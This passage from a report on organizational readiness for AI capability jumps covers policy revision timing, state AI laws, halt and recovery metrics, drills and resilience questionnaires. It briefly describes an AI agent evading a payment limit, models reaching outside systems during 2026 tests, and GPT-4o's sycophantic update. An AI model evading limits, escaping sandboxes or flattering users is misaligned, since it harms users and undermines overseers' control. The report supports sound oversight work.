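| 15 July, the date of the models METR reviewed | 118 | 138 | More than 140 |
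| 14 August, when Anthropic published its risk report | 88 | 108 | More than 110 |
| 5 November, when METR published its assessment | 5 | 25 | More than 27 |
| 10 November, when Anthropic said it had met the threshold | 0 | 20 | More than 22 |

The May date is the weakest start, because nobody had yet shown that the company had crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had objected only that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. The November dates are too late, because they leave out any delay in noticing, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. The fairest summary is a range. The earliest plausible start is 15 July and the latest is 10 November, so the three measures came 20 to 138 days after the start.

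The words "or expect" in the threshold make the start date even harder to determine. They let Anthropic act before benchmarks confirm a trend, which is sensible because the research behind a trend is already done by the time benchmarks confirm it. But a company chooses when to declare an expectation, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen. An auditor with full access should start timing from the first internal forecast that put the rate at double or more.

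The end date depends on what counts as a changed rule. Amodei described the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", so they belong under containment in the six-stage sequence. The lasting change may come with a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which in October the company planned to have by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework arrives on time and takes effect at once, the policy revision latency will be 66 days from the November statement or 184 from 15 July. Nobody can enforce the 14-day rule until Anthropic has another frontier model.

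The three measures may also not have been a response to the threshold at all. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and the policy's plan for this threshold does not include a delay. The plan calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal red-teaming and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic had finished part of this work early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the completion of the red-teaming goal to 6 October, 35 days before the company said it had met the threshold. The goal was to match or beat outside bounty hunters at finding ways past Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The latency for this part of the plan is negative, which is the best result an organization can get. Anthropic did not remove the finished goal from its roadmap until 19 October, however,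 so even this change has two dates on record.

### When slow revision is better

Fast revisions can be bad ones, because staff need time to learn a rule and the people it affects may know about problems that its drafters missed. If a hospital changes its rules on AI every two weeks, some of its doctors will be following last month's version. Anthropic had a related problem with its early testing schedule, which required evaluations every three months. It found that the schedule made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and in 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval gives testers more time but leaves their results more out of date, since the time horizons METR measures now grow about 3.2-fold in six months.

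Slow revision also makes promises believable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Such a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, less than nine months before it said it had met the research threshold, Anthropic replaced the promise with plans for itself, recommendations for the whole industry and some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is serious, and Anthropic did later delay training without being obliged to. But outsiders can no longer predict such a delay from the text of the policy, because the decision now depends largely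 on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders.

An organization should report how long it takes to tighten its policies separately from how long it takes to loosen them. Speed is desirable when tightening. When loosening, a long wait with outside consultation is usually a good sign, especially if the rule has just begun to cost the organization money. Anthropic's policy has some protection of this kind, since the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Neither requirement sets a minimum waiting period.

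A standing rule, agreed in advance and applied when a trigger occurs, can give an organization both speed and stability. OpenAI had one when it tested its upcoming model Astra in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework already defined a "critical" level of cyber capability, so the company did not have to write a new rule first. On 7 August, it disclosed that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). The disclosure itself did not protect any network, though, so the measured response time does not end there.

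A company that uses AI could adopt a standing rule such as "when our supplier replaces the model, the assistant loses access to customer accounts until it passes our tests." Applying this rule requires no policy revision, so policy revision latency would not measure the response. The company should instead record the time from the trigger to the action.

Standing rules work only for the jumps their drafters foresaw. Suppose one firm has no standing rules and needs 30 days to write a new rule after every jump. Another has standing rules that cover three jumps out of four and take 2 days to apply, but it needs 90 days to write a rule for the fourth. The second firm averages (3 × 2 + 90) / 4 = 24 days, which is faster than the first, but it takes three times as long to respond to the jump its rules don't cover. An organization should therefore measure how fast it applies its standing rules,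 how fast it writes new ones, and what share of past jumps its standing rules would have covered.

Someone outside the organization also needs to check when a standing rule is triggered. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internally used model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start with the company's own determination, so a slow determination does not break the rule.

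### State laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

Three American states now require some of these records by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

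New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

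Developers are already adapting their documents. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice. The framework also covers how the company approves updates and reports incidents.

California's requirement that developers explain their policy changes will be the most useful for measuring policy revision latency. It should fill the gaps in the "what prompted it" column of the version table and help coders distinguish responses to new models from minor edits. But the law does not require developers to publish when they noticed a problem or began a draft. Because developers have 30 days to publish a change, outsiders may date it up to a month late. A developer can also meet the annual review requirement while its framework falls a year behind its models.

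The incident reports will measure how fast companies report incidents, but much less how fast they notice them. In the testing incidents of 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed its first three six days after finding them. If these had been reportable incidents, and if publication had counted as a report, Anthropic would have met California's deadline and missed New York's. Neither state's law would have penalized the roughly three months in which nobody noticed the earliest incident. Google's disclosure, about seven weeks after developers learned of its incidents, would have missed both deadlines.

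Many near misses will never enter these records because California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly covers injury or death, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. The public will also see less than regulators. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents, so researchers may get incident counts without the dates they need to calculate latencies.

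Illinois's auditors could fill that gap from 2028, because they will be able to compare a developer's minutes, drafts and system logs with its published rules. The most useful information they could publish for measuring readiness is the five dates for each material change, with evidence that the developer followed the new rule.

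## Timing shutdown and recovery, in incidents and in drills

Revising a rule usually takes weeks, and an organization may have to stop an AI system long before the new rule is ready. Three durations describe how well it can stop the system and recover: time to detect, halt time and time to recover. Time to detect runs from when a system starts to misbehave, or a control around it fails, until a responsible person knows. Halt time runs from the decision to stop the system until it has stopped, so the organization needs to record the time managers spend deciding separately. Time to recover runs from the stop until the organization can provide the service safely again, with or without AI.

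### What a stop involves

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to pay small claims. Overnight, the supplier moves the agent to a stronger model, which finds a way around the insurer's payment limit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent makes its first payment above the limit |
| 11:30 | A clerk notices and alerts the duty manager |
| 12:10 | The duty manager decides to stop the agent |
| 12:15 | An engineer switches it off |
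| 12:55 | The last payment already in the queue goes out |
| 13:05 | A test claim confirms that payments have stopped |
| 14:30 | Staff begin to pay urgent claims by hand |
| Day 4 | The agent returns after staff have repaired and tested the limit |

The time to detect is 150 minutes, and the decision takes 40 minutes. The halt time is 45 minutes because money kept going out until 12:55. The engineer's log alone would give a halt time of 5 minutes.

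The duty manager may have spent most of those 40 minutes looking for somebody with permission to stop the agent. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, lists what an organization needs in a real incident: clear ownership, escalation paths, authority to decide, fallback options and tested procedures. The insurer could give that authority to a named person on every shift, with a deputy, and promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. If it requires two signatures for an expensive stop, both people have to be reachable at any hour.

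Managers also need to know what will replace the system, or they will hesitate to stop it. Suppose the insurer receives 400 claims a day and staff can pay only 100 by hand. After three days the backlog is 900. If the repaired agent can handle 500 claims a day, it needs nine days to catch up. The insurer should therefore record two recovery dates, when the service returns and when the backlog is cleared.

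An off switch may leave queued tasks, scheduled jobs or other copies of the agent running. To confirm a stop, engineers can send a harmless test task and search the logs for anything the agent did afterwards. They can also cancel the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems, which is useful even when the off switch works because it blocks copies that nobody remembered.

An exposed organization can suspend only what the model threatens, such as a telephone service that identifies callers by voice. The same three durations apply to that service.

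### ISACA's surveys of 2026

Few organizations seem to know how quickly they could halt an AI system. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, and published early results in March. When asked how quickly they could "immediately halt an AI system due to a security incident", 56% of respondents did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. The published figures don't account for the remaining 5%.

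In the full results, published in May, ISACA (2026) reported that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. *The AI Security Gap* reported that only 12% had such a process and tested it regularly. Even if all of that 12% were among the 32% who said they could stop a system within an hour, the other 20%, or five in eight of those who gave that answer, did so without a documented and regularly tested process.

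The poll measures what people believe, and it doesn't define its terms. "An AI system" could mean a website chatbot that one person can switch off or a fraud detector that every payment passes through. Respondents also had to decide when the hour began and what counted as halted. The insurer's engineer in the example might honestly have answered "five minutes".

The 56% is ambiguous too. A privacy lawyer may not know the halt time even if the company's engineers do, so the figure does not mean that 56% of organizations cannot stop their systems. It is still worrying, because people who work in audit and governance should be asking how long a halt would take. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 20% did not know. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it has some interest in finding a gap.

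*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September on a later ISACA survey, in which 71% of organizations had run no AI incident exercises, 3% had mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions for handling an incident), and 30% had not begun to address their response. The 71% applies only to Europe. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) separates the 494 European respondents from the full sample of more than 1,800 and gives a worldwide figure of 64%. Excluding the Europeans would lower that to about 61%. The runbook figures are probably European too, since other percentages in Mascellino's article match Hinton's European column.

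Worldwide, 8% of respondents said their organizations ran AI exercises regularly, and 17% said they included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises. Hinton lists three of the scenarios these organizations rehearse: leaks of sensitive data through AI systems, AI-enabled fraud, and misuse of generative AI by staff. An organization could practise all three without rehearsing what to do when a new model defeats one of its controls. Hinton also cites a survey of 3,200 decision-makers by Cohesity, which sells backup software. In that survey, 39% said their plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems, but only 3% thought their plans were suited to threats from frontier AI.

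### Why average recovery times mislead

An organization that times its incidents will probably want to average their durations. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is total recovery time divided by the number of incidents. Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, traces the measure to factory production lines, where the same parts break in the same ways and repairs take a predictable time. Software incidents vary far more, and their durations are skewed, with most short and a few very long.

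Suppose a team has ten incidents in a quarter. Nine last 20 minutes and one lasts 10 hours, so the mean is 78 minutes although the median is 20. If all ten incidents in the next quarter last 20 minutes, the mean falls by 74%, but the team may have recovered no faster and just not had a long incident.

Chance can also produce what looks like a trend. The Surfing Complexity blog post *MTTR* describes a simulation of 25 incidents a month, all drawn from one unchanging distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average stayed below 5 minutes for two months, jumped to about 12 in the third, fell steadily until the eighth and then rose sharply in the twelfth. A manager would have read these changes as a setback, a recovery and a crisis. The simulation uses an extreme distribution with infinite variance, and the post concedes that it does not prove that real incidents follow this distribution.

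Simulations of an actual improvement are therefore more persuasive. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Štěpán Davidovič of Google used the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a random draw many times to see how often each result occurs, and concluded that mean recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends. In one experiment, quoted in Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, the improvement worked in every simulation, yet mean recovery time got worse in 38% of simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for a third.

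Nash repeated the exercise with data from the Verica Open Incident Database, which holds more than 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organizations. The simulation compared each company's incidents with a second set in which every incident was 10% shorter. For most companies, the measured difference in means varied so widely that the shortened incidents often appeared longer on average, and often appeared to have improved by much more than 10%. Only a company with thousands of incidents got nearly reliable results, and even those were sometimes wrong.

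A rough calculation shows why it takes thousands. Take a service whose median recovery time is 30 minutes and for which one incident in 100 lasts 10 hours or more. If the durations follow a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, the mean is about 69 minutes and the standard deviation about 142. A 10% improvement lowers the mean by 6.9 minutes and the standard deviation to 128. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents needed before and after it is about

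7.84 × (142² + 128²) / 6.9² ≈ 6,000.

Detecting that a team had halved its recovery times would take about 170 incidents in each period. An organization that has to halt an AI system three times a year would need more than 50 years to collect that many for one period.

The mean also understates what customers go through. Brooker's *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* uses the same median and 10-hour tail. The operator's mean there is just over an hour, but customers experience a mean of around six, because a long outage affects more people than a short one and the operator counts each once. Six hours is the length of the whole outage, and someone who arrives partway through waits half of that on average. In the ten-incident example, the long incident accounts for 77% of the downtime. If a faulty AI system does harm for as long as it runs, the harm is likewise concentrated in the longest incidents.

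### Alternatives to the average

Davidovič, as quoted in a DEV Community post, advises measuring the step that the organization is trying to improve, because the other steps add noise. If the insurer buys better monitoring, it should look only for a change in time to detect. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes a team that tracked the stages of its incidents separately and used percentiles where the data were sparse or had major outliers. The team then studied the outliers individually.

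An organization can also measure the share of incidents that met a target. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a goal of containing more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes and detecting more than 80% of them internally, before a customer complains. GitLab also has a target for the mean. One terrible incident can't dominate a share, but for the same reason a share treats a 31-minute incident like a 31-hour one. GitLab therefore also tracks incidents that last more than an hour, and aims to bring their number towards zero. A share is still imprecise when there are few incidents, since 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

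Nash would stop using durations altogether, partly because people disagree about when an incident starts and ends. Nash suggests recording how many people and teams worked on each incident, whether executives had to step in, and how many near misses staff caught before anything broke. An earlier talk, *Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022), also proposed service level objectives, which are targets for how well a service works for its users. These measures are more useful than durations for explaining why a response was slow. Nash believes companies that study incidents this way have an advantage, but acknowledges having no data to prove it.

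Most organizations will shut down AI systems so rarely that they need no summary statistic. They can list every incident with the duration of each stage, put the longest at the top and write a sentence on what caused the delay. Durations still matter, because you can't tell from the number of people on a call whether the agent stopped in time.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published enough dates for outsiders to time its reversal of one model update almost completely. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

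| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman agrees with a user who calls the model "yes-man like" |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
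| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version by morning, and everyone has it by late evening |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of the causes |

Altman's first reply comes from The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The order in which users got the old version back comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The end point comes from Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

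The episode lasted about five days from first release to full reversal. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem, judge it and make a first change. The rollback itself took around 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI has not published when it made the decision, so the halt time is between one day, if it decided on Monday, and two, if it decided on Sunday. Either is much longer than the one hour that 32% of ISACA's respondents expected to need, although few of them run a service as large as OpenAI's, which *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts at 500 million weekly users.

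Detection is harder to date. Altman acknowledged the flattery on Friday and promised a fix, but OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback. Even before the release, some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the favourable results over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. A faster shutdown would not have shortened that part of the delay.

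Sunday's change to the instructions was containment. The Decoder cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who suggested that instructions alone could not undo a tendency that training had built into the model. OpenAI's account gives no test result for the restored version. On 2 May the company was still adding sycophancy tests to its release process, so the lasting change was not yet complete. (The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the longer account to a good outage postmortem.)

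The episode also affected companies that built products on OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, one of the connections OpenAI offered developers always pointed to the latest ChatGPT model. A company using it would have received both the update and the fix on OpenAI's schedule, unless it switched models itself. Such companies need a halt procedure that doesn't depend on the supplier.

The update caused a fault in behaviour and did not give the model a dangerous new ability. It was also easier to handle than a capability jump because OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore, and users saw the flattery and complained at once. If a model had learned to get around a limit on file access, users might not have noticed or complained, so a detection time of one to three days is probably optimistic for a jump.

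### Running a drill for a capability jump

Real stops are too rare and too varied to show whether a team is improving. In a drill, the organizer can keep the scenario constant, which removes much of the variation that makes MTTR unreliable. The organizer also knows exactly when the problem began, so time to detect is easy to measure, provided nobody tells the team there is something to find.

The scenario should involve a control that a stronger model could plausibly defeat. The insurer, for example, could simulate the overnight model change by planting a few harmless payments above the limit. The evidence should be ambiguous at first, as it was at OpenAI, with a few complaints but normal dashboards. A drill that opens by announcing that the agent is faulty skips the stage at which OpenAI lost the most time. Occasionally the right answer should be to leave the system running, or the team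 will learn to shut the system down every time.

A surprise drill gives a more realistic result. The insurer can tell staff that a drill will happen within the next two months and let only two or three organizers know the date. The possible times should include nights and weekends, and the organizers need a code word that ends the drill if a real emergency occurs. Anyone who would slow down a real decision should also take part. In a security firm's survey reported by Cyber Daily, 75% of respondents said that communications and legal considerations were slowing down decisions, so a drill without lawyers and press officers will probably be faster than a real incident. The lawyers and press officers can also prepare any notice that the law requires within a deadline.

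A tabletop exercise is cheap and can reveal that nobody knows who may stop the agent, but it cannot measure halt time. If an engineer at the table says that switching off takes five minutes, nobody will discover that queued payments continue for another 40 minutes. To measure halt time, the insurer must stop the real system or a copy with the same queues and connections. It can start with the copy and move to the real system at a quiet hour once staff have shown that the fallback works. If the drill uses a live model that attacks anything, the organizers must also check that the model can't reach outside systems, because several models did so during tests in 2026.

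At some point in the drill, the organizers should force the team to halt the agent. They might make the duty manager unreachable or disable the usual off switch, so that the team has to find the deputy or cancel the agent's access. Staff should then run the fallback for a couple of hours, long enough to count how many claims they can pay by hand. Afterwards they bring the agent back and repeat the tests it must pass before it handles money again. An observer notes when each of the six stages ends, and the organizers check those times against system logs because people remember times badly under pressure.

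A single run mainly finds faults, and a second run shows whether anyone fixed them. But a team that repeats a scenario also gets faster because it remembers the answers. Adding a new scenario helps to separate the two effects, as in this invented example:

| Run | Scenario | Halt time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments above the limit | 95 minutes |
| 2 | The same scenario, after repairs | 20 minutes |
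| 3 | A new scenario: the agent reads files it should not | 60 minutes |

The team improved by 75 minutes on the familiar scenario but by only 35 on the new one. If the two scenarios are equally hard, about 40 minutes of the improvement came from knowing what would happen. A second team could do the scenarios in the opposite order to show whether one is harder. The insurer should report the 60 minutes, since the next jump will be new to everyone.

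### Whether drill performance carries over

Marsh McLennan found that organizations that rehearse had fewer serious cyber events than those that do not. This comparison does not show whether a team that halts a system quickly in a drill will also do so in an emergency.

Drill times probably predict incident times better for some stages than for others. The technical part of a halt should take about as long in both, because the same engineer uses the same switch on the same system. Drills should be a weaker guide to how long the decision takes, because stopping the agent for an hour in a drill causes little disruption and everyone knows that the organizers approve. In a real incident, a manager may have to disappoint thousands of customers on the evidence of a few odd payments. Detection times from drills are the most doubtful of the three, because staff who expect a drill within two months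 look more carefully than usual.

An organization can check how well its drill times match real ones by recording the same timestamps in both. Suppose its last drill took 10 minutes to reach a decision and 20 to halt the system, and a real stop a few months later took 90 and 25. Halting took only five minutes longer, but the decision took nine times as long, so the next drill should put more pressure on the person who decides. One comparison is weak evidence, since the real incident may have been unusually confusing.

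A failed drill is easier to interpret than a successful one. If the deputy's password doesn't work during a drill, it won't work during a real incident either.

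## Judging questionnaires and maturity scores

A questionnaire costs far less than a drill, and it can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether a clerk would dare to stop a profitable system. Researchers and consultants often turn the answers into a score or a "maturity" level. Such a score is a useful leading indicator only if organizations that score well also do well when something goes wrong. The best evidence on this comes from earthquakes and the COVID-19 pandemic, so any conclusion about AI is an analogy.

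### Hollnagel's four potentials

Resilience engineering treats resilience as something an organization does. A hospital with an emergency plan and a stock of equipment is resilient only if its staff can adjust their work before, during and after a disturbance so that patients still get care. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) therefore rejects a single measurement of resilience and separately assesses four abilities, which later versions of the method call potentials.

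An organization responds well if its people detect an event, recognize that it matters, know what to do and when, and have the resources to do it. It monitors well if they notice changes inside or outside the organization that could soon cause trouble. Monitoring requires valid leading indicators, and Hollnagel warns that organizations often choose theirs based on a spurious correlation. Anticipating means looking further ahead, for example to new technology or new laws. If nobody acts differently after an event, the organization has probably learned nothing.

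Rare events are hard to learn from because people need frequent and fairly similar cases. Serious capability jumps may be rare for any one organization, but new models are released often. Hollnagel recommends studying what goes right as well as what goes wrong, so a company could review every release, including those that caused it no trouble.

Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid (later the Resilience Assessment Grid) is a set of questions about each ability. They are deliberately generic, and each organization has to adapt them. A company that uses AI might do so like this:

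| Potential | Question in the grid | Version for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | How fast can the organization respond, and for how long? | If our supplier replaced our assistant's model tonight, how soon could we restrict it, and how many days could we work without it? |
| Monitor | How does the organization know its indicators are valid? | Which outside tests do we watch, and did they warn us about the last model that mattered? |
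| Anticipate | What picture of the future do its leaders use? | Which of our controls would a much stronger model defeat first, and what have we done about it? |
| Learn | Does the organization study successes as well as failures? | What did we change after the last model release, even if it went smoothly? |

Raters can begin by giving each ability one of six labels: excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient or missing. They should judge how the organization normally works, not how its latest accident turned out.

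Averaging the resulting profile loses most of the information. Suppose "excellent" counts as 5 and "missing" as 0. A school that gets 4 for responding, 1 for monitoring, 0 for anticipating and 3 for learning averages 2, and so does a school that gets 2 for everything. The school with uneven ratings acts quickly once it knows about a new model but tends to find out late, so it mainly needs somebody to watch for releases. The other school would gain little from that, because it would still respond slowly.

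Even a good profile does not guarantee good performance. Hollnagel's later chapter on the grid, *RAG*, acknowledges that an organization may not realize its potentials when the need arises.

Researchers have so far adapted the grid more than they have tested it. In *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022) reviewed twelve studies, all of which reported that the grid helped explain how front-line staff manage complex work. But the reviewers could not tell how the hospitals had acted on the resulting suggestions or whether care had improved. Only one study repeated its assessment, although the grid is supposed to track an organization over time.

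The versions also differed widely. In one British acute medical unit, 77 nurses answered 37 questions, 23 about responding and only three about anticipating. Two studies of anaesthetists used 57 questions. According to Safi and colleagues, Hollnagel does not consider the grid suitable for comparing organizations. Comparisons between versions this different would mean little anyway. Outside health care, Klockner and Meredith (2020), in *Measuring resilience potentials*, tried the grid in a large Australian road transport organization. They found that it gave an effective snapshot but did not check this against later events.

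### Woods on systems near their limits

Hollnagel also argues that if more things go right, fewer must go wrong, but this is true only if the total stays the same. Suppose a patching team can fix 12 flaws a week. If the number of new flaws rises from 10 a week to 15, the team fixes two more than before but leaves three open. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes what happens when demands outgrow an organization in this way.

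In this account, every system has a boundary beyond which its usual ways of working fail. A brittle system collapses quickly when pushed past that boundary. A system with "graceful extensibility" adapts instead, as its people bring in new resources, change their priorities or call on other groups. Hospital emergency departments do this when a mass-casualty event brings in far more patients than their normal routine can handle.

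Woods describes three ways this ability to stretch breaks down. In decompensation, people use up their capacity to respond while the problems keep growing, as when urgent patches arrive faster than staff can install them. Groups can also work at cross-purposes, each pursuing its own goal in a way that makes another group's harder to reach. A security team might ban a new AI model while the sales department rewards staff for using it. Finally, an organization can get stuck in an outdated approach and explain away the evidence against it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. An AI example would be a team that still postpones fixing all minor flaws even though models can now combine them into serious attacks.

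Woods wants to measure the risk of saturation, the point at which current demands have used up all of a unit's capacity to respond. An organization judges this risk by comparing its remaining capacity with what present and coming demands will require. Remaining capacity includes a patching team's spare capacity, which is relatively easy to count, and the time of the managers, testers and lawyers who must approve a change, which is harder to count but can also run out.

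Woods also warns that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them think, because staff quietly make up for weak points. Managers see good results and may then cut the slack that made them possible. This is a serious problem for any questionnaire that managers fill in, since they may give high ratings to a department that is close to saturation. Woods's evidence consists of case studies, which are good at explaining how a failure unfolded but can't show how often a given score would have predicted it.

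### The Benchmark Resilience Tool

Researchers in New Zealand developed the Benchmark Resilience Tool, a standard questionnaire that organizations can use to find their weak points and compare themselves with others. Resilient Organisations (2013), the research programme behind the tool, lists 13 indicators under three headings: leadership and culture, networks, and readiness for change. The indicators include decision-making, situational awareness, cooperation across departments, and stress-testing plans. Most of them would matter as much in a sudden jump in AI capability as in an earthquake.

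Stephenson, Vargo and Seville presented an early version in *Measuring and comparing organisational resilience in Auckland*. Their web survey was answered by 249 people in 68 organizations, fewer than four per organization on average, so one optimistic manager could noticeably raise an organization's score.

The full tool later had 53 items. *Short-form version of the Benchmark Resilience Tool (BRT-53)* (Whitman, Kachali and colleagues, 2013) tested two 13-item versions, found that both gave scores close to those of the full tool, and recommended the better one as a replacement. A shorter form should bring more replies. But "valid" here means that the short form agrees with the long one, which supplied its items. Staff who overrate their employer on the full tool will probably do so on the short form too.

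A study of Dutch hospitals, *How well prepared are hospitals for future crises?*, based its interviews with board members on the short form. The board members perceived their hospitals as resilient to acute crises. After several waves of COVID-19, they may well have been right, but they were judging organizations they ran.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI, but for whole countries. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a society can draw on right after a shock. Possible indicators include the supply of cybersecurity professionals and the rate at which organizations adopt patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term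 measures such as training and security standards.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. They identified several things to improve, including stockpiles for health emergencies, but they could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough". Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how Australia compares with other countries. They sensibly gave no overall score. An organization that rates its own readiness for AI faces the same difficulty, but can avoid this by setting its target in days or minutes.

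Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to assess how companies that supply AI agents affect everyone else's resilience, and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. A widely used product adds to society's vulnerability because more people depend on it. The company adds to coping capacity by giving users monitoring tools and help during incidents, and to adaptive capacity through red-teaming, limits on risky uses and open reporting of failures.

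A company could do well on all of this and still be slow to protect itself, so the result doesn't measure its own readiness. The result is more useful to the company's customers. For example, an insurer choosing a supplier for its claims agent should ask whether the supplier will help it detect and stop a fault. Public documents can answer that only in part, because they describe what help a supplier offers but not how well it works, especially outside working hours.

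### Preparedness and recovery after disasters

That is a discouraging result, but the surveys reached only firms that had survived. If preparation mainly keeps firms from closing, a survey of survivors will miss the benefit. Suppose 100 prepared and 100 unprepared firms go through the same hurricane:

| | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Firms before the hurricane | 100 | 100 |
| Closed for good | 10 | 40 |
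| Survived | 90 | 60 |
| Recovered fully | 54 | 36 |
| Recovered, as a share of survivors | 60% | 60% |
| Recovered, as a share of all firms | 54% | 36% |

A researcher who could reach only the survivors would conclude that preparation made no difference. These numbers are invented, but researchers could make this mistake with real data. Averaging only the flaws that a team has closed similarly leaves out the worst outcomes.

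For *Organisational Resilience and Recovery for Canterbury Organisations*, Kachali, Stevenson and colleagues (2012) gave local organizations a shortened resilience questionnaire two to five months after the September 2010 earthquake near Christchurch and received 376 usable responses. A firm that had just coped well would naturally rate itself as resilient, so even a close match between scores and recovery would not have shown that the scores could predict recovery.

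The survey is more informative about why organizations closed. Affected organizations in the town centre of Kaiapoi closed for 11 days on average, while producers and sellers of everyday goods closed for two. Firms in the town centres and in hospitality most often blamed damage to the surrounding area and the wait for an engineer to inspect their building. Official cordons kept others out. Only a quarter of trucking firms closed, probably because they could work from elsewhere and the roads were mostly intact.

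A firm with excellent staff and a good plan could stay shut because of a problem with a neighbour's chimney. Similarly, an organization with a software flaw can remain exposed while it waits for its supplier to write a patch. A questionnaire about leadership and teamwork will not reveal such dependencies unless it includes questions about them.

In 2013 another survey, *Earthquake Impacts, Organizational Resilience and Recovery of the Accommodation/Food Services Sector*, compared three sectors in the same region. The sectors differed significantly in resilience, but hotels and restaurants did not differ significantly from the other two in recovery. This comparison of whole sectors can't show whether more resilient hotels recovered faster than less resilient ones.

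### The pandemic as a test of preparedness scores

COVID-19 was a much larger test, because many countries had received preparedness scores shortly before it began. The Global Health Security Index, released in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, rated 195 countries on 140 questions and ranked the United States first and Britain second. In the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary part of the World Health Organization's monitoring system, outsiders assess a country's capacities in 19 technical areas.

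In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared the two scores with COVID-19 outcomes in the first half of 2020. The scores agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of r = 0.82 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). But their correlations with COVID-19 deaths per million people were only 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE. These correlations are positive, so if anything, countries with better scores had more deaths. The share of people aged 65 and over was a far better predictor, with each additional percentage point associated with about 10% more deaths.

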